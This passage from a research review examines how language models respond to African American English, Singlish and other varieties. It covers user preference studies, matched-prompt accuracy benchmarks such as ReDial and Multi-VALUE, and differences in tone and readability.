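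GPT-4 also narrowed the gap between standard and non-standard varieties, but only because its imitations worsened more for the standard ones. They were 14% more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's for non-standard varieties and 39% more for standard ones. For demeaning content, the increases were 1% and 25%. As an invented example, suppose that GPT-3.5's imitations averaged 1.8 for stereotyping among speakers of non-standard varieties and 1.5 among speakers of standard ones. Increases of 14% and 39% would bring both averages to about 2.1, closing the gap but leaving both groups worse off. An evaluation that tracked only the gap would count this as an improvement.

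The instruction combined dialect, formality and tone, so the ratings can't show which caused the offence. The American and British raters may have been reacting to a chummy tone, which can feel like a stereotype even when the grammar is standard. Some written comments do point to dialect itself. One AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing AAE, and a Singaporean called the "super exaggerated Singlish" in one reply slightly cringeworthy.

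Pass rates of over 95% in Li and de Wynter's study suggest that newer models can write convincing AAE, but a model can get the grammar right and still write a caricature.

### What AAE speakers preferred

People used the Berkeley form to rate how good a reply was, but not to say which variety of English they would choose. Two American studies from 2025 came closer to measuring that preference.

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) started with 100 machine-written conversations between a person and someone in a role such as doctor, teacher or shop assistant. They treated the second speaker as the chatbot and had three models (Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o) each translate its lines into AAE at low, medium and high strength. They then compared these nine AAE chatbots with one in SAE. The translation changed only the wording, so all ten chatbots gave essentially the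 same advice.

Twelve students at one university read the transcripts and rated them on five-point scales for comprehension, warmth, trustworthiness and other qualities. To take part, raters had to have grown up around AAE, used it often for at least five years, and used it in three or more settings, such as with family and at work.

The SAE chatbot scored best on every quality, with the clearest leads for trustworthiness and for suiting its role. Scores fell as the amount of AAE rose. Raters found the low- and medium-strength AAE versions about as inoffensive as the SAE one, so offense wasn't their main objection. The high-strength versions, which scored worst, respelled words to suggest pronunciation more than three times per turn. Some raters remarked that most of the models wrote like a young man, although the instructions described a middle-aged woman.

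The results were different for speech, where eight raters heard the conversations in synthetic voices. They rated a chatbot with an African American voice and SAE wording above one with a standard American voice and the same wording on all the conversational qualities, including warmth and how willing they were to talk to it. With a little AAE in its wording, the African American voice still scored higher for warmth and similarity to the rater, but with a lot of AAE it again did badly. Finch and colleagues call the gains modest. Each accent also came from one short recording, the African American one from an interview and the other from a collection of audiobook readings, so raters may have liked one speaker better. If the result holds, though, it rules out the explanation that AAE speakers disliked the written imitation because they don't want a chatbot to sound Black.

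*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) had far more participants and recorded their behaviour as well as their opinions. It recruited 498 Black Americans who used AAE and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who used queer slang. Each person watched two videos of under a minute and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A simulated assistant offered help in SAE for one video and in the participant's own variety or slang for the other. Participants could accept the help or click "I'll figure it out myself".

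The offers were ready-made phrases that combined a friendly opening with a moderately confident one, roughly "Happy to help, I'd say it's...", and left out the answer itself. Because no answer was shown, people couldn't judge the assistant by whether its answer looked right, and their reliance on it measures only their willingness to trust it. GPT-4 translated the phrases into AAE, and the researchers kept only those that at least four of five checkers recognised as AAE.

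The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the help | More from SAE assistant (0.12) | No significant difference |
| Trust | Higher for SAE assistant (0.19) | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher for SAE assistant (0.20) | No significant difference |
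| Frustration | Lower with SAE assistant (0.21) | Lower with SAE assistant (0.25) |
| Sense of a social presence | No significant difference | Higher for slang assistant (0.23) |
| Overall preference | SAE assistant (0.44) | No significant difference |

AAE speakers consistently favoured the SAE assistant, but most of the differences were small, and they were smallest in how people behaved. These figures exclude about a fifth of the AAE group, who didn't think the AAE assistant used AAE successfully. Some of them may have found its AAE especially fake, in which case the full group would have liked it even less.

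In their written reasons, AAE speakers mostly praised the SAE assistant for being easy to understand (78 comments), formal (58) or reliable (27). Of those who commented on the AAE assistant, 44 indicated that it resonated with them. One wrote, "Her answers felt more like me talking." Far fewer called it disrespectful (about 1.4% of comments), but some did so forcefully. One person disliked the idea of an AI using such language, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". Another said the assistant sounded as if it didn't know how to speak proper English.

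Queer slang is a set of words and phrases rather than a full variety with its own grammar, so it is a side issue here. The results are still a reason not to generalise, because the same experiment, with the same videos, found a clear preference in one group and none in the other. Basoah and colleagues suggest this is because people usually learn AAE at home as children and queer slang later in life.

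These studies settle only that AAE speakers in the United States would, on average, prefer an assistant not to use AAE unasked when it gives information or a service in writing. The preference appeared both among a dozen students who read long conversations and among about 400 adults who took a quiz, and the two studies' weaknesses differ enough for their agreement to count as evidence.

Neither study tested the situation that Fleisig and colleagues measured, in which someone writes in AAE and gets an answer. In the student study, the researchers translated only the chatbot's lines, so raters saw a chatbot using AAE with a person who hadn't used it. In the quiz, the questions were in SAE and participants clicked buttons. An assistant that starts in AAE with someone who has given no sign of wanting it presumes something about them, and people may object to that more than to an AAE reply to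 a message written in AAE.

### Speakers outside the United States

There is little evidence from elsewhere. In *DialectLLM* (2026), which describes a system for generating conversations in dialect, native speakers of Australian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English compared 100 pairs of replies per variety and chose the one closer to how a model should respond in their dialect. One reply in each pair came from a version of the system meant to write like an assistant, and the other from a version meant to write like a user.

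The raters' comments suggest that people hold an assistant to a different standard from a person. Dialect that seemed natural in a user's message struck them as wrong in a reply. An Irish rater found the user-style version too colloquial, and a Scottish one said that a model shouldn't copy "ye" or "youse". But the raters were asked only about replies in dialect, so their answers don't show whether they would have preferred standard English to both versions. The answers do suggest that asking only which variety users want is too coarse. A Scot might want an assistant to understand and use "Hogmanay" for New Year's Eve but not to address them as "youse".

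### Erasure or courtesy

Linguists use the term "standard language ideology" for the belief that one variety of a language is correct and the others are failed attempts at it. Smith and colleagues argue that chatbots spread this belief by answering everyone in SAE. People tend to trust what machines produce, so the English that chatbots always use starts to look correct. If writing in another variety gets worse answers, its speakers also have a practical reason to stop using it when they type. Smith and colleagues compare this to the pressure Black students feel to adopt SAE in American classrooms, and call the online version "digital code switching". They acknowledge that its psychological harm needs more research. The argument is plausible, but the evidence that chatbots affect users this way comes from schools and other kinds of automation, not from long-term chatbot users.

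The opposing view is that a reply in standard English is simply polite, as it is between strangers. A Londoner who gets a question from a Glaswegian answers in London English, and neither finds this odd. An answer in Scots would probably sound like mockery. People often use a non-standard variety to show that they belong to the same group as the listener, and an assistant belongs to no such group. Basoah and colleagues attribute some AAE speakers' discomfort with assistants that write AAE to the assistant claiming an identity it can't have, however good its grammar.

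The comparison with a stranger is imperfect because a Londoner speaks London English from growing up there, whereas an assistant has no native variety. A company trained it to write one kind of English by default, and it can write others when told to. It also departs from that default more for some users than for others. In Kou and colleagues' tests, commercial chatbots partly followed British spelling and hardly followed AAE. This looks like deference to prestige, but spelling "colour" with a "u" is also easier and less risky than borrowing someone's grammar, and Kou and colleagues say their comparison can't separate the two explanations. Some models accommodated Nigerian Pidgin, which Kou and colleagues class as stigmatised, more than British spelling, and a simple ranking by prestige doesn't predict that.

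Both sides can also cite the user studies. People who consider standard replies polite can point out that AAE speakers prefer them, while those who think such replies erase other varieties can answer that users learn to expect SAE from machines, and can quote the participant who thought the AAE assistant couldn't speak properly. Finch and colleagues also raise the possibility that this expectation is learned, and suggest that preferences might change as people get used to chatbots that write other varieties. This can be tested, and needs to be. Otherwise, people can use the argument to explain away any preference for SAE, which comes close to telling AAE speakers that they're wrong about what they want.

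Letting users choose would avoid much of this. Kou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sandoval and others as evidence that Black American participants want a choice. Companies would still need a default for users who haven't chosen, and for written answers to AAE speakers the current evidence favours SAE. But users who want SAE can still object to condescension, and the default replies that Berkeley's raters found condescending were already almost entirely in standard English.

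## The same question in two varieties: correct answers

Judgments of condescension depend partly on the reader, but the correctness of an arithmetic answer does not. Several research teams have therefore made matched prompts by rewriting questions from published tests in a second variety of English, then compared a model's scores on the two versions. Because the correct answers are known, a program can do the marking, which avoids the rating habits that complicate the Berkeley results. The method's main weakness is still that the two versions of a question may differ in more than variety.

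### Making the second version

#### Rewriting by speakers

In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired speakers of African American English (AAE) to rewrite 1,216 questions from seven tests. The resulting test set, ReDial, covers programming, logic, school mathematics and planning. A typical planning question lists the steps of a job, how long each takes and which steps must come before others, and the model has to find the shortest possible total time.

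Thirteen self-described proficient speakers of AAE rewrote the questions. They had to make each question sound natural without changing numbers, units, names or code, and they could add filler words. A second speaker then checked that each rewritten question sounded natural, and people who didn't speak AAE checked that it kept the essential information.

AAE speakers know things about the dialect that no list of features contains, but when they rewrite a textbook question to sound like their own speech, they may change more than the dialect. One original question in ReDial reads "Given a mathematics problem, determine the answer", and its AAE version opens with "Bet, so here's whatsup". This changes the wording from formal to casual as well as from SAE to AAE, and ReDial has no casual SAE version that would separate the effects of the two changes.

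Some small changes of meaning also went uncorrected. One logic question states that bears in zoos "are not wild" and asks whether it follows that not all bears are wild. In the AAE version, the bears "ain't considered wild". The model must use only the premises, and a bear that nobody considers wild could still be wild, so a model that reads the AAE version strictly would be marked wrong despite reasoning correctly. Other changes help the model. The AAE version of one programming question explains why each worked example gives the result it does, while the SAE version gives no explanation.

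#### Rewriting of tweets by crowdworkers

ReDial starts from standard text and adds AAE versions written for the dataset. The AAVE/SAE Paired Dataset instead starts from real tweets that a program had identified as AAE. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then wrote the SAE versions.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) found that this rewriting changed more than the dialect. Workers were instructed to remove emoticons, spell out abbreviations such as "lol" and correct the punctuation, all of which make a text more formal. They were also told to keep swear words, apart from the n-word, but many removed them anyway. In over 10% of pairs, the AAE tweet contained more swear words than the SAE version, so a model that responds more coldly to the AAE tweet may be reacting to the swearing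 rather than the dialect.

This is almost certainly the collection that later papers call ParallelAAVE. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, credits ParallelAAVE to a 2020 paper by Groenwold and others and describes it similarly, as AAE tweets that people rewrote in SAE. The tweets have no correct answers, so none of the accuracy figures below come from them. The flaw matters for studies that use the pairs to compare a model's tone or its opinion of the writer.

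#### Rules from a linguists' atlas

Rewriting by hand is slow, so *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that does it by rule. The program implements 189 of the 235 features in the eWAVE atlas, across 50 varieties. It labels the subject, verbs and other grammatical parts of a sentence, then finds where the chosen variety's rules fit. It applies a rule every time if the atlas lists the feature as pervasive or obligatory, 60% of the time if the feature is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30% of the time if it is rare.

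Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, give the example "She is always studying". The zero copula rule deletes the form of "be", which gives "She always studying". The full set of AAE rules also adds habitual "be", which gives "She always be studying".

The program converts that sentence well, partly because "always" suits a habit. It does worse with others. In an example from the form speakers used to judge its output, it turned "What was it called?" into "What-all have been it called?"

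Speakers checked 92 of the rules. They accepted the results of every rule more than 81% of the time, and of most rules more than 95% of the time. But a sentence in a variety with many features undergoes many changes, and one wrong change makes the whole sentence wrong. If each change were right 95% of the time, a sentence with eight changes would be right only about two-thirds of the time. When speakers checked complete questions, they accepted 82.7% of those altered into Chicano English but only 66.1% of those altered into Indian English. The checkers included eleven speakers of Indian English, but only one of urban AAE and none of Singaporean English.

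The program's mistakes can make a gap look larger than it is. Ziems and colleagues tested BERT, an older language model, on questions about a passage. Its score fell by 6.4 points when the program rewrote the questions in Indian English, but by only 4.9 points after speakers of the dialect corrected them. The program can also make a gap look smaller than it is, because it changes grammar but not vocabulary. Its rules come from descriptions of speech, which may not match what people type.

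Some researchers have a language model do the rewriting. *EnDive* (2025) gave GPT-4o three example sentences for each variety and asked it to follow them. This method can rewrite sentences that rules can't handle, but it then tests models on another model's imitation of a dialect.

### ReDial's results in 2024

Between September and December 2024, Lin and colleagues tested 13 models, most of which have since been overtaken. On average, the models answered 59.7% of the questions correctly in SAE and 52.9% in AAE. Every model did worse in AAE. The table shows results for five of them when they were not told to reason step by step.

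| Model | Correct in SAE | Correct in AAE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | 0.9 |

The gap was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3 8B. Lin and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that a model got right in one version and wrong in the other. It measures whether those questions split between the two versions more unevenly than coin tosses would be likely to.

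Planning questions made up a fifth of the test but accounted for about four fifths of the correct answers GPT-4o lost in AAE. Its planning score fell from 78.3% in SAE to 31.2% in AAE. When Lin and colleagues told it to think step by step, its AAE planning score rose to 66.2%, and its overall gap shrank from 11.6 points to about 4. GPT-4o could evidently follow most of the AAE planning questions, but often got them wrong when it answered without working through them. The older GPT-4, however, had a larger gap with the instruction (11.5 points) than without it (6.7 points). Telling models to restate the question in SAE first also left a gap.

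Models may have lost some marks even when their reasoning was sound. Lin and colleagues report that GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement rather than an instruction to give the function that name. A marking program that looks for the function by name will reject an answer that uses a different one, even if the code works. This is still a failure to understand AAE, but a user could correct the name in seconds.

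### The same test in 2026

In August 2026, Yang published results for eight models on a modified ReDial, as part of a study that mostly looks for the source of the gap in how models split up text and how developers train them. These are the scores with step-by-step reasoning. (The paper's results give the larger Qwen model as 27B, and its list of models gives 32B.)

| Model | Correct in SAE | Correct in AAE | Gap in points | Increase in errors |
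|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 | 34% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 | 5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 | 13% |

GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% in SAE and 88.0% in AAE, a gap of about three points. It therefore made 8.9 errors per hundred questions in SAE and 12.0 in AAE, or about a third more. The three strongest models show the largest proportional increases in errors because they make so few in SAE.

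Without step-by-step reasoning, all eight models again did worse in AAE, by between 2.1 and 5.2 points.

Yang also used McNemar's test, and the published scores alone confirm some of the gaps. By its scores, GPT-5.5 answered 117 of the 1,200 questions wrong in SAE and 154 in AAE. The evidence for a real difference would be weakest if it never missed the same question in both versions, because the most answers would then have changed. Even then, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 30 tries. By the same calculation, the gaps for GPT-5.5 mini, Qwen 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B are also significant at the 5% level. Only the gap for Qwen 3 27B is certain to remain significant after a strict correction for the study's 16 comparisons. The others might, depending on how many questions each model missed in both versions. The two smallest gaps, for Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 27B, could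 be chance.

Yang's questions differ slightly from those Lin and colleagues used. Yang rebuilt the set from the original seven tests, removed duplicates and repaired faulty questions. One had asked for "the nth number in the newman conway python_function" because someone had mistakenly replaced "sequence" with "python_function". Yang also made the planning questions harder by requiring answers expressed in seconds. Most of the repairs Yang describes restore or polish the standard text. If the AAE versions didn't get the same care, some of the gap may come from the polishing.

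Llama 3.1 70B was tested on both the original ReDial and Yang's version, which allows a rough comparison. With step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy gap between the two varieties was 4.9 points on the original and 4.4 on Yang's version, so the changes to the test probably didn't affect the gap much. If so, the strongest models have become more accurate in both varieties, but AAE still increases their errors by a similar or larger proportion. In 2024, AAE raised o1-preview's errors by about a quarter, from 10.8 to 13.4 per hundred.

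### Knowledge questions in six varieties

ReDial covers only AAE. In October 2025, Pan and colleagues published results for AAE, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singaporean and Southern US English. They used Multi-VALUE to alter the questions in three multiple-choice tests and left the answers in SAE. The tests were BoolQ, with yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google; SciQ, with science exam questions; and MMLU, with exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, which were all small models even at the time.

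Pan and colleagues calculated the loss of accuracy both for all the questions that the program had altered and for only those that the model had answered correctly in SAE. The table gives GPT-4o mini's losses in percentage points.

| Variety | BoolQ, all altered questions | BoolQ, only those right in SAE | MMLU, all altered questions | MMLU, only those right in SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 1.9 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
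| Appalachian | 2.0 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| Chicano | 0.5 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Indian | 2.3 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 9.2 |
| Singaporean | 3.1 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Southern | 1.9 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 7.6 |

On SciQ, where GPT-4o mini got nearly everything right in SAE, it never lost more than 2.6 points by either method.

#### Why the second method gives bigger losses

Pan and colleagues emphasise cases where a model answers a question correctly in SAE but fails in another variety. Their headline figure, a loss of up to 20%, is based only on questions first answered correctly in SAE. It therefore excludes questions that the model got wrong in SAE but right in the other variety.

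Gemma 2B's results show how misleading this can be. The model answered 34.1% of the MMLU questions correctly in both SAE and Singaporean English. Yet in Singaporean English it missed 21.6% of the questions it had answered correctly in SAE, the largest such loss in the study. It therefore lost about seven correct answers per hundred questions (21.6% of 34.1), and must have gained about seven on questions it had missed in SAE. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that scores 34% is often guessing, and almost any rewording will change some of its guesses.

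GPT-4o mini guesses less, but it also gained some correct answers while losing others. On MMLU questions in Singaporean English, it lost about eight correct answers per hundred and gained about five, a net loss of 2.8 points. This model's net loss is usually two to three points, and the net loss is the figure to compare with ReDial.

The figures for all altered questions have a different problem, which affects Chicano English most. The program altered only 6,772 MMLU questions for that variety, but Pan and colleagues compared the score on those with the SAE score on all 11,672. GPT-4o mini lost only 4.8% of the answers it had right, so the dialect can't account for all of its 6.1-point drop. The altered questions were evidently harder. For AAE, Indian and Singaporean English, the program altered nearly all the questions, so the comparison is much fairer.

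#### Which grammar does the damage

Multi-VALUE can apply one rule at a time, so Pan and colleagues could look for the grammar that caused the losses. Three rules stood out:

- Existential "it", as in "It's some food in the fridge" for "There's some food in the fridge".
- Zero copula before a noun phrase, as in "She a teacher".
- "Y'all" for "you".

For each rule, they took the questions that it could change and that the model had answered correctly in SAE, and compared the loss of correct answers from that rule alone with the loss from all the dialect's rules. Each of the three rules alone produced at least 45% of the full loss on its own questions, and between 64% and 85% in the American dialects. These percentages can't be added together because each applies to a different set of questions. They also include only answers that went from right to wrong, so some of the loss may come from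 guesses that would have shifted after any single change to the wording.

The effect of existential "it" is the easiest to explain. Someone who asks "Is it a tunnel under the river?" (an invented example) may want to know whether a tunnel exists, but an SAE reader will look for something that "it" refers to. The effect of "y'all" is more surprising, since the word is hardly ambiguous. Dropping "the" rarely did harm, although it is one of the more visible features of several Englishes.

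### Whether any unusual text would do the same

Models tend to do worse on text unlike their training data, including text full of typing errors, so the gap may have little to do with dialect itself. Pan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They measured perplexity, which rises as the probability a model assigns to each successive word falls. Applying the rules for Singaporean English raised perplexity the most and also lowered accuracy the most. If unfamiliar text is the whole problem, training a model to cope with messy writing should help speakers of every variety.

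Lin and colleagues tested this explanation by adding typing errors to the SAE questions until they were at least as improbable under three models as the AAE versions. The two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3 Medium, still did worse on AAE.

Yang made a similar comparison and found that AAE lowered accuracy by 3.09 points. Random changes to the characters of the SAE text, and translations into languages such as French and Yoruba, lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23 points. One of the random changes, deleting 15% of all characters, made the ReDial questions harder to predict than AAE did but lowered accuracy less.

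Yang's figures need checking, however. The experiment used nine small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Yang doesn't explain how the results were pooled or whether the models reasoned step by step. The figure of 3.09 is also the same as GPT-5.5's gap in the main results, although GPT-5.5 wasn't one of the nine models. That may be a coincidence, or a number may be in the wrong place.

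The losses from noise and translation are also oddly small. Deleting characters at random should sometimes remove a digit, which makes an arithmetic problem unanswerable, and it would be surprising if models of this size solved problems in Yoruba almost as well as in English. Lin and colleagues found the same order with another method, so AAE probably lowers accuracy more than noise does, but the size of the difference is unreliable.

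Even then, dialect may not be the whole reason. Noise leaves a question's phrasing intact, whereas ReDial's writers rephrased whole sentences, added asides and sometimes shifted the meaning. Lin and colleagues also made AAE versions by rule, and these reduced accuracy less than the speakers' versions did, even when the rules inserted as many features as they could. They conclude that the rules miss much of what makes real AAE difficult for models, such as its idioms and conversational habits. But the same result would also appear if the speakers had changed things besides dialect. The words that best distinguished the speakers' versions from SAE included "gotta" and "up" (as in "wrap it up"), which are common in casual SAE.

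ReDial has no control version in casual SAE, written by SAE speakers under the same instructions, like the informal SAE requests that Kou and colleagues used. The ReDial gap is therefore best interpreted as the combined effect of writing in AAE and writing casually.

### From test scores to ordinary help

The results apply best to requests that resemble the tests, such as homework, code and schedules. For these, a reasonable estimate is that a strong recent model makes three more errors per hundred questions when they are written in dense AAE. The increase is probably smaller for someone who uses only a few AAE features, because Lin and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell further as their rules inserted more features. Many people would probably use only a few when asking for Python code.

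Ordinary requests are also harder because, unlike the test questions, they may not spell out everything a model needs. ReDial's checkers sent back any version that seemed to have lost essential information. They would probably have sent back a message like the tenant's "I been paid the deposit", which SAE readers can take to mean the opposite. The tests therefore leave out many of the cases in which knowing the variety matters most. They also allow only one attempt, whereas a user who notices a misreading can correct it. The first difference makes the tests easier than ordinary use and the second makes them harder, but the scores don't show which matters more.

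The marking program also checks only the final answer. If two students both got the right number from an assistant, one with a clear explanation and the other with a thin or patronising one, both replies would get full marks.

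## The same question in two varieties: tone, detail and explanation

Researchers have compared whole answers using word counts, readability formulas, similarity to a reference text and scores from another model. Two studies did this with matched prompts, one using exam questions in AAE and the other using instructions in AAE and Singlish. Both found differences between the answers, but most were small, and some favoured the non-standard variety.

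### Explanations of exam questions

In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that newer ones have since replaced. They took 2,850 questions from MMLU and 1,333 logic questions from another test, and had a language model rewrite them in AAE. The models had to explain their reasoning in under 400 words and then choose an answer. The researchers asked for the explanation in SAE whichever variety the question was in, so the models weren't supposed to imitate the user.

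The main measure was the Flesch score, which is higher for easier text:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

| Model | Flesch score, SAE question | Flesch score, AAE question | Length, SAE question | Length, AAE question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.5 | 48.5 | 352 | 353 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.4 | 51.4 | 172 | 170 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 58.0 | 359 | 363 |
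| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.8 | 52.4 | 247 | 250 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 45.2 | 50.1 | 260 | 262 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.6 | 62.8 | 163 | 168 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.7 | 43.3 | 231 | 229 |

Every model used simpler language in its explanations when the question was in AAE, but the explanations weren't noticeably shorter. The biggest difference in length was about five words, with the longer explanations given to AAE questions. The 400-word limit may have hidden a difference in the two models that wrote around 350 words.

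Small changes in wording could produce GPT-4's eight-point rise. If sentence length stayed the same, a 350-word explanation would need about 33 fewer syllables, which a writer could achieve by changing "approximately" to "about" eleven times. In a second comparison in the same paper, GPT-4's gap is only 5.0 points.

Zhou and colleagues also used LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories. Explanations of AAE questions contained more pronouns, more social words such as "friend" and more positive words such as "nice" than explanations of the same questions in standard English. This suggests a warmer tone, but the differences were tiny. In GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, social words rose from 20.5 per thousand for standard English questions to 22.4 for AAE questions, and emotional words rose from 17.8 to 20.2. That is less than one extra word of each kind in a typical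 explanation. Word lists also ignore context, so "good" can count as positive emotion in "copper is a good conductor".

The models' explanations were also more tentative for AAE questions. Some of that caution may have been appropriate, because the models were wrong more often on these questions. The seven models' average accuracy fell by 11 points in social science, 10 in the humanities, 7 in science and mathematics and 4 in logic.

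These losses on MMLU are several times larger than the net losses that Pan and colleagues found for GPT-4o mini, and the way the questions were rewritten in AAE is a likely reason. One computing question asked which statement about a "remote procedure call" is true. The AAE version asked which one "hold weight", and an option about calling procedures in "a different language" became "It can't holler at procedures made in a foreign language", which replaces a technical term with a joke. Zhou and colleagues present this as a rare failure. They had GPT-4 Turbo turn 100 questions back into SAE, and 93.7% of the checks found no change in meaning. This shows that GPT-4 can usually recover the original, but it doesn't show that a speaker of AAE would have written the AAE version.

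Bad rewrites also affect the comparison of style. The average readability scores include explanations of wrong answers, so part of the difference could come from a model explaining a different answer because the rewrite changed the question.

The clearest disadvantage for AAE was inconsistent answers. Zhou and colleagues put 63 questions to each model ten times (100 in the paper's main text). GPT-4 averaged 88% correct in SAE and 76% in AAE, and all seven models gave conflicting answers to the same question more often in AAE.

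### When simpler means worse

A lower reading level could mean that the model underestimates the person asking, but it could also make the explanation better, since few students want college-level prose for its own sake. The paper lists "decreased" readability in answers to AAE among the likely harms, although readability increased by the paper's own measure.

It matters more whether the simpler text leaves something out. *MIRA* (2026), a test of health answers in two languages, checks for "underinformative simplification", in which an answer drops the mechanisms, thresholds, timelines or risks that a person needs to judge their situation. Take two invented replies about a fever: "See a doctor if it lasts more than three days" and "See a doctor if it doesn't get better soon". The Flesch formula rates the first as easier to read, even though only the first includes a specific time limit.

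Models may also match the style of the question. *Lost in Translation* (2026) varied the fluency of 190,911 writing-related prompts in non-native English and found that 34 open models mirrored the prompts' wording and rhetoric. The answers also got slightly worse as fluency fell, losing 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five in quality for each point lost on a four-point fluency scale. Learner English isn't a dialect, but if models write plainly for anyone who writes plainly, casual SAE should get the same treatment as AAE. Zhou and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no casual SAE version.

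A warm tone can also be a sign of either better or worse treatment. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), which examines model-written feedback on students' writing, cites research showing that teachers, especially white teachers, overpraise minority students and avoid substantive criticism for fear of appearing racist. Such feedback would look kinder in a count of positive words, but the student learns less from it.

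### Sounding like a group and stating membership

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara had earlier found that models served users worse when a short biography described them as having little education or poor English, but they didn't test dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared stating a user's group with showing it through dialect. They asked two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to respond in one short sentence to each of 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics.

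In three of the six conditions, the instruction was in SAE and came with a biography of a white, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, it had no biography and was in SAE, AAE or Singlish. The two models produced 26,628 answers across the six conditions.

Haq and Saldías compared each answer with the original Wikipedia text using BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context. Scores were typically around 0.88. The similarity column below shows the difference from the white biography in the first three rows and from SAE without a biography in the last three. The figures for uncompleted sentences cover only Gemma, because Qwen always complied.

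| User | Sentence not completed | Difference in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| White, stated | 20.7% | baseline |
| Black, stated | 28.9% | −0.008 |
| Singaporean, stated | 18.8% | −0.010 |
| SAE, no biography | 4.5% | baseline |
| AAE, no biography | 5.4% | −0.003 |
| Singlish, no biography | 0.8% | +0.007 |

The effect of dialect is the difference between AAE or Singlish and SAE when no biography is given. On both measures, AAE did very slightly worse than SAE, and Singlish did slightly better. Only Singlish, then, brought answers closer to the reference than SAE did, although the paper's abstract has this as a finding about dialect in general.

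Most of the difference between stating a user's group and writing in its dialect comes from including a biography in the prompt at all. Even for a white user, adding one raised the share of sentences Gemma left uncompleted from 4.5% to 20.7%. Changing only "White" to "Black" raised it by another eight points, which is good evidence that the stated race mattered. About 98% of these failures were requests for more text, such as asking the user to finish the sentence. Haq and Saldías count them as refusals and conclude that dialect makes models refuse less, but for AAE the drop comes from removing the biography.

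The biographies resemble real use, since many assistants store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. A person who once mentioned being Black could therefore get different answers without mentioning it again.

The dialect prompts are less realistic. The AAE instruction includes the phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", which is garbled in any variety. Haq and Saldías checked their wording against published descriptions, not with native speakers, and acknowledge that the prompts aren't natural dialect. Both dialect instructions also mention that the user needs help, whereas the SAE instruction without a biography doesn't. The Singlish prompt may have done better because of the friendly request, not the dialect. Since the Wikipedia text stayed in standard English, the study doesn't show how well either model understands a question written in Singlish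 or AAE.

### What similarity scores miss

Similarity to Wikipedia is an odd way to judge an answer to a person. One of Gemma's replies to the Black user ended with "Good luck with your sales work." That remark lowers the similarity score whether the user finds it pleasant or patronising, because Wikipedia articles don't contain such remarks. A correct answer to a Singlish question, written in good Singlish, would probably score lower too, since the reference is in standard English.

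Factual errors, however, may barely change the score. When asked about the former US congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., who resigned in 2012, the models gave the year he left Congress as 2010, 2011 or 2013, in sentences that otherwise read much like an encyclopedia. The same weakness appears in Zhou and colleagues' repeated questions, where GPT-4's accuracy was 12 points lower in AAE but the average similarity between its repeated answers was only 0.02 lower.

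Haq and Saldías also used a program that estimates how negatively a text portrays people. Compared with SAE without a biography, the estimated probability of a negative portrayal was 0.006 higher for AAE and 0.016 higher for Singlish. They interpret this as a sign of rawer, less sanitised content. But the program doesn't measure how a text treats the user. A sentence that mentions a politician's criminal conviction is more negative than one that leaves it out, and it may also be more informative.

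The main example doesn't support the paper's interpretation well either. The paper says that the dialect prompts got blunter answers about Jackson, and quotes one that mentions his 2013 conviction. But according to its appendix, Qwen gave that answer to the SAE instruction without a biography. Gemma's answer to the Singlish instruction didn't mention his legal troubles.

### Models as judges

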